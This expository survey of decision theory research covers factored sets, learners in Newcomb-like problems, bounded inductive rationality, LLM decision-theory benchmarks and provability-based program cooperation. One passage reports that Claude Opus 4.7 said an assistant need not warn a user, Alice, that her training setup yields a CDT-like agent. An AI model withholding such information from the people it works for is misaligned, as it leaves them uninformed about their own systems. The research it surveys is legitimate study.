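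Functional decision theory needs counterfactuals about mathematical facts, which finite factored sets failed to provide. Garrabrant had hoped to infer an order among mathematical facts from the probabilities that a logical inductor assigns to them, but he expected those probabilities to often include sets of four nearly equally likely possibilities. When the worlds 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally likely, the first bit is independent of the second bit and of the XOR of the two bits, but it cannot be orthogonal to both in any factored set. It would then have to be orthogonal to the two taken together, and because together they determine the first bit, it would have to be orthogonal to itself. Only a constant can be orthogonal to itself, and the first bit is not constant.

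Garrabrant, who invented the theory, already had doubts about its practical value three years before MIRI ended its support for the work. When Filan asked on AXRP how the work would reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, Garrabrant answered that he sometimes thought it wouldn't be useful and that he should do something else. At other times he found that more direct proposals raised the same questions. One was to build "myopic" AI systems, which optimize only for local or near-term results. To define "myopic", he wanted better accounts of time and of the boundary between an agent and its environment.

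### Coincidences, infinite sets and missing algorithms

Inferring time from independence requires assuming that independences in the data aren't coincidences, and the equally likely worlds are one case where that assumption fails. Another would arise if the noisy line flipped exactly half of all bits, because the second bit would then be independent of the first despite being computed from it. Cryptographers do this deliberately when they combine a message with a random key so that the result reveals nothing about the message.

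Pearl's method rests on a similar assumption. But probabilities such as one half and one quarter are common, especially for a reasoner who has no reason to think one possibility more likely than another. Garrabrant suggested adding symmetries to factored sets, such as swapping any two bits, and thought this was the extension he was most likely to work on.

The restriction to finite sets is also hard to remove. An endless series of coin tosses, with each toss as a factor, shows why. The questions "Are they all heads?" and "Are they all tails?" both depend on every toss, so they shouldn't be orthogonal. But whenever the tosses are independent, at least one of the two events has probability zero, and an event with probability zero is independent of everything. The two questions are independent under every such distribution, so the fundamental theorem fails.

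With infinitely many coin tosses, some variables don't even have a history. To find out whether there are only finitely many heads, one can ignore any finite number of tosses, so no smallest set of tosses determines the answer. Garrabrant wanted an infinite theory partly because it might describe continuous time and be useful in physics. He conjectured that the theorem would still hold for finitely many factors, even if the factors themselves were infinite.

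For someone with real data, the most serious limitation is the lack of a general procedure. Garrabrant proved the order in time by hand in both of his examples, and he didn't know whether a program could always decide if an order follows from a given list of orthogonalities. A program could search for a factored set that fits the list but breaks the proposed order. If it found none, a larger one might still exist, and he had no upper bound on the size of the sets it would need to check. He also told Filan that the method works best for experiments that can be repeated a great many times, which excludes most of what happens in a person's life.

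### Factored space models and later extensions

The 2024 paper brought the theory closer to the language of causal inference. Garrabrant and colleagues renamed orthogonality "structural independence" and presented factored sets as an alternative to causal graphs. Magdalena Wache wrote most of the paper and worked out the relationship to graphs, Matthias Mayer found a more elegant proof of the fundamental theorem, and Sam Eisenstat had contributed earlier ideas. In December 2024, the paper still listed MIRI as an affiliation for these three and Garrabrant. The other two authors, Leon Lang and Holger Dell, were at universities in Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Copenhagen. Their involvement shows that the subject could attract academics, but we would expect that whether the work was irrelevant to AI safety or only too slow to help with it.

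They proved that one can translate any causal graph with finitely many values into a factored space. For each variable, the translation uses one factor per combination of values that the variable's direct causes might have. If rain makes a street wet, there are three factors: whether it rains, whether the street would be wet if it rained, and whether it would be wet if it didn't. The first factor determines which of the other two decides whether the street is wet. In the translation, structural independence between the original variables matches d-separation exactly, and "strictly before" matches being an ancestor in the graph. Some factored spaces can't be translated into graphs, so factored spaces can represent some patterns of independence that graphs can't.

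They also strengthened the fundamental theorem. Establishing structural independence no longer requires knowing that two variables are independent in every distribution in which the factors are independent. It is enough that they stay independent under all sufficiently small changes to the factors' probabilities, since this rules out coincidences like the one with the two fair coins.

Other researchers had already worked on parts of the problem. Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens published a method in 2017 that infers causes from independence between functions of two binary variables, much as in the two-bit example. Garrabrant and colleagues claim their framework is more general because it allows any finite number of discrete variables. Another approach, causal abstraction, uses separate causal models for the detailed and simplified descriptions of a system and then relates the models. A factored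 space can include both descriptions, such as those of a gas's particles and its temperature.

*Factored Space Models* gives definitions and proofs but no algorithm for finding a factored space from data. Its authors were interested in using the theory to interpret neural networks, as others had done with causal abstraction, but did not develop the idea. More attention went to the theory's mathematical limits. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) restates the theory for measurable spaces, the general setting of modern probability theory, with the finite version as a special case.

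## Learning agents in Newcomb-like problems, 2021–2026

Most of the theories described so far prescribe how an ideal agent should choose. Even for the infra-Bayesian program that takes one box when facing an accurate predictor, the designers built in the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Developers of modern AI systems train them by repeatedly adjusting them towards whatever earned more reward, and rarely specify how they should decide. Any decision theory such a system has is therefore a by-product of its training.

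### Rewards that depend on the policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and two colleagues studied how a common type of reinforcement learning agent behaves when a predictor anticipates its choices. None of the four worked at MIRI.

Their everyday example is a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. Careful driving will probably look better, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But once such cars are common and people know they always drive carefully, other drivers cut in front of them. Journeys then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, not the effect of everybody knowing that the car always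 will.

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the agent's action. In a Newcomb-like decision process, they can also depend directly on the agent's policy, which is its probability of taking each action in each state. Unlike most of game theory, this model doesn't require other agents to respond rationally.

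Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem uses small payoffs: 10 for a full box B and 5 for box A. The predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take only box B, but can't foresee the random draw that settles the matter. She fills box B with probability p. One box is then worth 10p on average and both boxes 10p + 5:

| Agent's policy | Average from one box | Average from both boxes | Average for the policy |
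|---|---|---|---|
| **Always one box** | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| **One box half the time** | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| **Always both boxes** | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Within each row, both boxes are worth 5 more. Yet the best policy is always to take one box.

### Why learners end up with ratifiable policies

A value-based learner estimates the reward that follows each action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries the others. Suppose it starts out taking only box B, apart from rare experiments. The predictor nearly always fills the box, so each experiment with both boxes yields 15 instead of the usual 10, and the learner starts to take both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often and both estimates fall, but the estimate for taking both boxes stays 5 higher. The learner ends up with 5 a round instead of 10.

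The final policy is what philosophers call ratifiable, and the better one is not. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. Bell and colleagues proved that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. Their proof assumes that the learner ends up almost always taking the action it rates highest, and that its estimates become accurate for the policy it settles on. If the policy were not ratifiable, the learner would eventually rate some other action higher and move away from the policy. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning satisfy the accuracy assumption if they never stop exploring and the rewards change smoothly with the policy.

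When an agent plays against an opponent that follows the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium. A value-based learner that converges on a policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma will therefore defect against its own copy, as causal decision theory (CDT) recommends, even though nobody programmed it to follow CDT.

However, the result depends on details of the set-up. If the predictor foresees the act itself with a fixed accuracy, even when the act is chosen at random, each action has a stable average reward. The problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, and the same learner will eventually take one box. A learner that assigns values to whole policies instead of single actions also tends to find the policy that evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends. A learner that stops exploring early may keep taking one box because it never finds out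 that the second box adds 5.

The source of the reward can matter too. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed Agency*, considered an agent that tries to maximize a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected value of the agent's action. Both the agent's own decision theory and the overseer's then guide the agent. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an overseer who has to score the choice without looking into box B would favour taking both boxes if she reasoned causally and taking only box B if she reasoned evidentially.

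### A learner that never settles

Some learners never reach a ratifiable policy, even though one always exists when rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death knows the agent's policy and has gone to the city where he expects to find the agent. The agent dies if it chooses the same city as Death and receives a reward of 10 if it survives.

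Suppose the agent takes the action it rates higher 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. While it favours Damascus, Death is there with probability 0.9, so staying is worth 1 on average and fleeing to Aleppo is worth 9. The agent's estimate for Aleppo rises until it favours Aleppo, and then the same happens in reverse. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which this agent can't do because it always favours one city, so it switches back and forth forever. It survives 18% of the time, compared with 50% if it tossed the coin, and its chances get worse as it explores less.

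Another standard learner, softmax, gives similar probabilities to actions with similar estimates, so it can learn to mix. In simulations of an asymmetric version of the problem, it reliably found the best policy, which is to flee two thirds of the time, provided that its sensitivity to differences between the estimates increased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which softmax fails. The only ratifiable policy is to mix the three equally, and learning moves the agent away from that policy whenever it gets close.

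They suspected that the same failure occurs in a more natural game. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies its probabilities, and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. If the agent mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper looks best. Once the agent mostly plays paper, scissors looks best, and so on. In their simulations the agent kept cycling, but they couldn't prove that it always would.

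These theorems apply better to simple learners that keep a table of estimates than to today's language models. Bell and colleagues did not analyse policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's action probabilities directly and which developers often use to train language models. They also expected most real situations to be only partly Newcomb-like.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Standard learners can end up with bad policies. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes what a good learner should achieve. Demski was still at MIRI when the paper came out.

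They start from a problem for an agent that knows every mathematical fact. A safe option pays 0.5. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent knows it will choose, the other is worth more, so no agent can both know what its options are worth and always choose the better one.

Their bounded agent learns from a long series of decisions instead. In each round it picks an option and estimates the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hypothesis has the same form: it recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two requirements:

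- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to test it by following its recommendation. The total of rewards minus promises over these tests must fall without limit.

The hypothesis "play safe and get 0.5" is always correct, so its total stays at zero and the agent can't keep rejecting it. From some point on, the agent must therefore estimate at least 0.5, and by the first requirement it must receive at least that much on average. The risky option yields nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent has to play safe in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

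Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, but no more than its current wealth. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward the agent gets by following its recommendation. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so none is shut out for good. In one of their schemes, the first hypothesis on the list receives an allowance of 1/n in round n, or about 14 in total over a million rounds. If that hypothesis is "take the risk and get 1", it has to outbid the safe hypothesis, which soon bids 0.5, and it loses its whole bid every time it wins, so it can win fewer than 30 of the million auctions.

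The theory is intended to avoid assuming that agents know all of mathematics, but it also avoids assuming realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment correctly. Its guarantees hold for any sequence of problems and rewards. A hypothesis only has to recommend actions and promise rewards that those actions deliver. However, the agent is guaranteed to do well only relative to the hypotheses on its list, and it needs slightly more computing time than they do.

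A BRIA learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and in simple cases of this kind it generally agrees with EDT. This is consistent with the result about value-based learners because the predictors are different. The guarantee applies when taking one box ensures the high reward, so the predictor must foresee every choice, including the tests. In Bell and colleagues' version, an agent that normally takes both boxes but randomly tries taking only one finds it empty, because the predictor didn't foresee the experiment. Demski and Garrabrant's would-be security guard has the same problem when he tries to learn from random thefts.

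Oesterheld and colleagues chose not to define rationality by regret, the standard that Kosoy and Appel use. In the problem above, an agent that always takes the safe option has a regret of 0.5 per round, measured against the risky option's supposed payoff of 1, which no agent could ever collect. The agent could reduce this regret by choosing at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues doubted that rationality requires randomizing, especially since minimizing regret can mean earning less.

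When two BRIAs play a game against each other, each must in the long run get at least what it could guarantee with a single fixed move. Any outcome that gives both players more than that is possible, at least approximately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, BRIAs can learn to cooperate, even though each considers only the current round, but they can also end up very close to mutual defection. Whether two agents that meet this standard of rationality cooperate therefore depends on what they happened to learn.

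The criterion also concerns only the long run and doesn't help with one-time decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues left some questions open, including whether it could help anyone build a better AI system.

### What language models know and what they prefer

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of decision theory questions for language models. It tests competence with questions that have a correct answer whichever theory one accepts, such as what EDT recommends in a given case. It measures attitudes separately, with questions whose answers depend on the theory, such as whether to take one box or two. According to the research organization Epoch AI, the dataset, now called DTBench, has 407 competence questions and 130 attitude questions. Oesterheld wrote most of them, and a second expert checked every answer. Random guessing scores 40% on the competence questions.

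In 2024, models that did better on the competence questions, and more capable models in general, were more likely to take one box. Anthropic found a similar trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). Better reasoning may lead to one-boxing, or more capable models may have absorbed more writing by people who favour it, and the correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations.

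In June 2025, every model in an informal test, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, took one box, though their reasons varied. The tester warned that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones and that different wording might change the answers. A follow-up in early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, added the smoking lesion problem, in which EDT advises against smoking. The models chose to smoke, which together with one-boxing matches what functional decision theory (FDT) recommends. Both puzzles are famous, however, so the models may just be repeating popular answers.

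Some attitude questions also measure more than attitudes to decision theory. In one, an assistant notices that Alice's machine-learning program will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 said no in all four trials. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but *Opus 4.7 Part 1* points out that the question is obviously about other things too.

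Anthropic has published an index of conceptual reasoning that uses DTBench's competence questions. Anthropic's reason was that reducing the risks from AI involves many questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof. A developer is therefore using this research to test models' reasoning, though not to make them safer.

Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour instead of opinions. They had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. With no mention of similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, the results differed widely:

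| Model | Response to rising similarity |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5** | Always defect at 0%, always cooperate from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| **GPT 5.4 mini** | Defects at every level, even 100% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never above that level |
| **GPT-4o** | Chooses more or less at random, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

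Many of the models that cooperated treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. With the payoffs from 0 to 3 that Soares and Fallenstein used, cooperating then has the higher expected payoff above 50% similarity if a player who doesn't match always defects, but only above 75% if that player does the opposite of whatever the model does. The models usually made the first assumption but occasionally the second.

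The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and seldom about the good of both players, so they don't seem to have cooperated out of kindness. But some hardly followed a consistent theory, since Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Ordinary training seems to have given these models different dispositions, some of them unstable.

### Changing a model's decision theory by training

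The 2024 paper that introduced the dataset raised the question of whether training a language model in Newcomb-like situations would make it favour CDT in general, even on abstract questions. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports a first experimental answer.

The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. For each version, the model produced 16 answers at a time. The experimenters scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average.

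Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperating answer is paired with 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, and averages −0.07 points. Each defecting answer is paired with 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, and averages 1.07. The group's average is 0.5, so training reinforces defection and discourages cooperation. If all 16 cooperated, each would earn 1 point, compared with 0 if all defected, but the method compares answers only within a group. When every answer in a group makes the same choice, none scores above average and the model learns nothing.

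After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the EDT side to the CDT side and 2 moved the other way. The model never agreed before training that cooperating with a copy is irrational, but it agreed in 18 of 20 trials afterwards.

Training in this case shifted Kimi's stated decision theory, although the reward depended only on its moves in a game. The shift was partial and depended on the wording of the question. When the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi still answered no every time. It's also unclear whether defecting in training was a mistake under any decision theory. One reader who prefers FDT thought FDT would probably recommend defection there too. That view has some merit because the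 training rewarded only doing better than the rest of the group.

The experimenters chose the game and the scoring to make the effect easy to produce. They thought it very unlikely that developers would train a commercial model on anything so close to a twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Training with many interacting agents could have a similar effect, but the push towards CDT might be much weaker. Developers might also easily cancel it by training for the attitudes they want. When asked for the best decision theory, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 trials.

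## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Open-source game theory studies games in which computer programs can read each other's source code before they move. This gives them much more information than players had in the experiments with language models, which at most included how similar the other player was. Two programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma even though the people who submit them care only about their own payoffs. Economists and computer scientists began this work in the 1980s, MIRI took it up in 2013, and groups in Berkeley and Zürich have since extended it.

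### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz's example program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and traced it to two economics papers from the 1980s. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, two CliqueBots earn 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so the pair of CliqueBots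 is an equilibrium.

CliqueBot is brittle. If somebody adds a comment to a copy's code, the copy will defect against the original, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. A version in Python will defect against a version in C++. A designer could add a list of acceptable partners, but would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it. Each program could instead run the other's code to see what it does. Two programs that simply run each other never finish, though later work on simulation found ways around this.

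### Löb's theorem and FairBot

Barasz and colleagues instead had programs search for proofs about each other, an idea they developed at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Their simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs because programs can be coded as numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

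Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, though this result is hard to guess. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither is instructed to go first, so both searches seem bound to fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) wrote that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome without a hint, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first.

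The notation □p means "p is provable". Löb's theorem states that if a formal system can prove □p → p, then it can prove p. This is surprising because □p → p means only that p is true if it has a proof. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If Peano Arithmetic could prove merely that the hypothesis is true if it is provable, it could prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not the hypothesis was true.

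With FairBot, a statement of the form □p → p follows from the program's own code. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". The argument, which Vladimir Slepnev found first, goes like this:

1. From the code, Peano Arithmetic can prove that the first program cooperates if B is provable, and the second if A is provable. That is, □B → A and □A → B.
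2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
3. By step 1, both programs then cooperate. So Peano Arithmetic proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, it also proves "A and B".
5. Each program finds the proof it was looking for, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem does the hard work in step 4. Its proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let C be "both programs cooperate":

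1. Construct a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ is provable, then C".
2. Suppose Ψ is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. From these two facts it can prove C.
3. If C is provable, the programs find the proof and cooperate, so C is true. Together with step 2, this shows that if Ψ is provable, then C is true.
4. But that is exactly what Ψ means, so we have just proved Ψ.
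5. Since Ψ is provable, C is true.

One self-referring sentence replaces the endless chain of proofs about proofs that the programs would otherwise need. The argument leads to cooperation rather than defection because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects only when it finds none.

FairBot is much less brittle than CliqueBot. Two FairBots written in different programming languages will cooperate, and so will many pairs that use different formal systems for their proofs. But FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against CooperateBot.

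PrudentBot needs a stronger formal system for its second check. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Ruling out such a proof requires knowing that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an axiom for the second check.

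Barasz and colleagues did not recommend a best program, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. They looked for a weaker standard of optimality that would rule out such contrived opponents but did not find one.

### Limits on the length of proofs

The programs of 2014 were mathematical formulas with no limit on how long they could search for a proof, but a real program has to stop at some point. Critch, then at MIRI, limited FairBot to k characters per proof and showed that two such programs still cooperate if k is large enough. He published the result in a logic journal in 2019.

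He needed a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. In a simple form, it concerns a statement p(k) about the number k. Suppose the formal system can prove that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then p(k) does have such a proof for every k above some threshold. The theorem doesn't give the size of the threshold.

Critch also showed that the programs don't have to resemble each other. Roughly, any two programs will cooperate if each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and searches longer when its opponent's code is longer.

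### DUPOC, CUPOD and ten open problems

Critch later moved to the University of California, Berkeley. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, used two mirror-image programs to show how hard it is to predict such games:

- DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limit of k characters.
- CUPOD(k), for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect against it, and otherwise cooperates.

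The limit on proof length can change what CUPOD does. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because even the proof that DefectBot defects is longer than 10 characters, but with a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

For large k, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect, even though CUPOD seems kinder. CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it, while DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Both results again follow from Löb's theorem. For example, a proof that both CUPODs defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists and they find it. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science what a DUPOC would do against another DUPOC, and about 95% predicted that its proof search would run out and it would defect.

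They also studied programs that look for proofs of conditional statements. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's cooperation. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. For large k, they proved these outcomes:

| Pair | Outcome |
|---|---|
| **DUPOC and DUPOC** | Both cooperate |
| **CIMCIC and CIMCIC** | Both cooperate |
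| **DUPOC and CIMCIC** | Both cooperate |
| **CUPOD and CUPOD** | Both defect |
| **DIMCID and DIMCID** | Both defect |
| **CUPOD and DIMCID** | Both defect |

The results also hold when the opponent's move is uncertain. A randomized version of DUPOC searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. If q is 0.9, the probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 0.8.

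A practical objection is that the search takes far too long. The programs in the paper try every string in alphabetical order, so the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answered that the theorems don't depend on the order of the search. If the first string the programs try is the right proof, they cooperate almost at once. That is true, but it requires someone to have found the proof beforehand.

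They ended up with ten open problems:

1. Prove Löb's theorem in a more intuitive way, with a whole proof that refers to itself instead of the sentence Ψ.
2. Find the conditions under which a population that contains DUPOCs evolves until every program rewards cooperation that others can easily verify.
3. Show that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.
4. Write a DUPOC that finishes its search and cooperates with itself on an ordinary computer.
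5. Determine what CUPOD and CIMCIC do against each other.
6. Determine what DUPOC and DIMCID do against each other.
7. Extend the bounded version of Löb's theorem to a full logic of provability that keeps track of how long proofs are.
8. Use that logic to improve the software that Barasz and colleagues wrote for calculating outcomes, so that it also reports the proof lengths.
9. Find out whether PrudentBot has a version with limited proofs.
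10. Design a program for a game with a third move, worse for the opponent than defection, that aims first for mutual cooperation and then for mutual defection.

Symmetry alone doesn't solve Problem 3. Critch and colleagues pointed out that DUPOC and CUPOD aren't perfect mirror images, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in a program's code doesn't swap them inside the proof checker that the program uses. If they were mirror images, they would make opposite moves, and since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate.

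### Swapping the two moves

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved Problem 3 by designing a proof system in which the symmetry does hold. They worked at ETH Zürich, Oxford, Toronto and other institutions, and none listed an affiliation with MIRI.

Their system adds two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each move, and an axiom that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1. The axiom leaves open which is which. So if one swaps the two symbols everywhere in a valid proof, the result is another valid proof of the same length. The rest of the argument is short:

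1. Swapping the two moves everywhere in DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD, and the reverse.
2. DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD will cooperate with it. CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC will defect against it. Each statement is the swapped version of the other, so with the same limit k, either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeed, DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. If both fail, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.
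4. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so both searches must fail.

DUPOC therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates, as Critch and colleagues had conjectured, and this holds for every k. Step 2 needs care because a sentence about a program has to refer to it by its code number, and an ordinary numeral stays the same when the symbols are swapped. Duclaux and colleagues built each program's name out of the two move symbols, so the swap turns DUPOC's name into CUPOD's.

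The theorem applies only to this proof system. In a system that fixes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a statement and its swapped version may have proofs of different lengths, so one search might succeed where the other fails. The original conjecture also covered such systems, and the new argument doesn't settle it for them.

Duclaux and colleagues also showed that DIMCID defects against every program. This corrects the answer to an exercise that Critch and colleagues had marked "easy", which said that DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate. DIMCID looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In logic, that statement is true whenever DIMCID defects, because its premise is then false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore be enough to make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. MIRI's agent with the choice between $5 and $10 goes wrong in much the same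 way. The correction also solves Problem 6, because DUPOC can't find a proof that DIMCID will cooperate, so both programs defect.

### What a failed search costs

Other pairs are harder to analyze because one program will cooperate only if it can prove that its opponent's search for a proof failed. For example, suppose a "troll" program defects if it can prove that its opponent is exactly CUPOD, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC, the troll's search fails, so it cooperates. But DUPOC will cooperate only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the troll's search through all proofs of up to k symbols failed.

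Some failures have no proof that short. For example, a program might look for a proof that it will defect against itself, cooperate if it finds one, and otherwise defect. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it finds none and defects, and the statement it was trying to prove is true but has no proof within the limit.

For the troll and similar cases, a short enough proof would also give a proof, about k symbols long, that the system has no contradiction of about that length. Work by Harvey Friedman in 1979 and Pavel Pudlák in 1986 gave a lower bound on the length of such consistency proofs. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is still an open question whether one of roughly k symbols exists.

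The same question affects two of the ten problems. For Problem 5, Duclaux and colleagues showed which of three outcomes follows from each possible answer, but couldn't determine which answer is right. For Problem 9, they constructed a PrudentBot with limited proofs. It does defect against CooperateBot, but it cooperates with itself and with DUPOC only if the short proofs exist. Otherwise, it defects against both. Barasz and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving PrudentBot a stronger formal system for its second check, whereas in the version with limited proofs both checks use the same system and limit.

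Problem 3 was solved by a short argument once somebody chose a suitable proof system. This suggests that at least some of the problems were open because too few people had worked on them, not because the subject is intractable. That explanation does not fit the unresolved pairs, which lead to a question that logicians have studied for decades.

### Checking the proofs by computer

Duclaux and colleagues formalized their results in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and theorems, and AI agents wrote most of the code, about 159,000 lines in two months. A reader still has to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should, but doesn't have to trust the agents.

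About 96,000 of those lines replace a single assumption. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the system can prove that a given proof exists, using a second proof at most a constant number of times longer. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, in which the second proof's length may grow as the 16th power of the first's. This is still enough for Löb's theorem, which needs the bound only for proofs much shorter than k.

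This work determines the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairs from a set of 12 programs. The other nine depend on the open question about failed searches. The Lean code proves what the programs would do without running them, because the searches would take too long. The work therefore doesn't solve Problem 4, which asks for a DUPOC that runs on an ordinary computer.

### Equilibria among eight programs

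Once we know the outcome of each pair, we can ask which programs people would choose. Duclaux and colleagues studied a game in which each player picks one of eight programs, or chooses among them at random. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1.

Besides CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD, the set includes four programs that run the opponent's code against simple test programs. TitForTatBot makes the move its opponent would make against CooperateBot. OBot cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. EBot defects against any program that would cooperate with DefectBot, and cooperates with most others. DBot does the opposite of what its opponent would do against DefectBot.

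The game has infinitely many equilibria, but all of them are mixtures of 21 "extreme" ones:

| Chance that both cooperate | Extreme equilibria | Programs each player uses |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 16 | DUPOC, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both |
| **11/18** | 1 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) |
| **0** | 4 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot |

The figure of 11/18 is the sum of the probabilities of the pairs that cooperate. Two CooperateBots meet with probability 1/4, a CooperateBot and an OBot with probability 1/3, and two EBots with probability 1/36.

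Of the 21 equilibria, 16 are fully cooperative because each player can use any of four strategies, and every combination of these is an equilibrium. The larger number of cooperative equilibria doesn't by itself make cooperation more likely than defection.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. It is the only program that appears in all of these equilibria. For example, suppose a player picks CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DUPOC with probability 1/3. An opponent who switches to DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DUPOC, an average of 2, which is no better than cooperating. If the player picked CooperateBot any more often, the opponent would do better by defecting.

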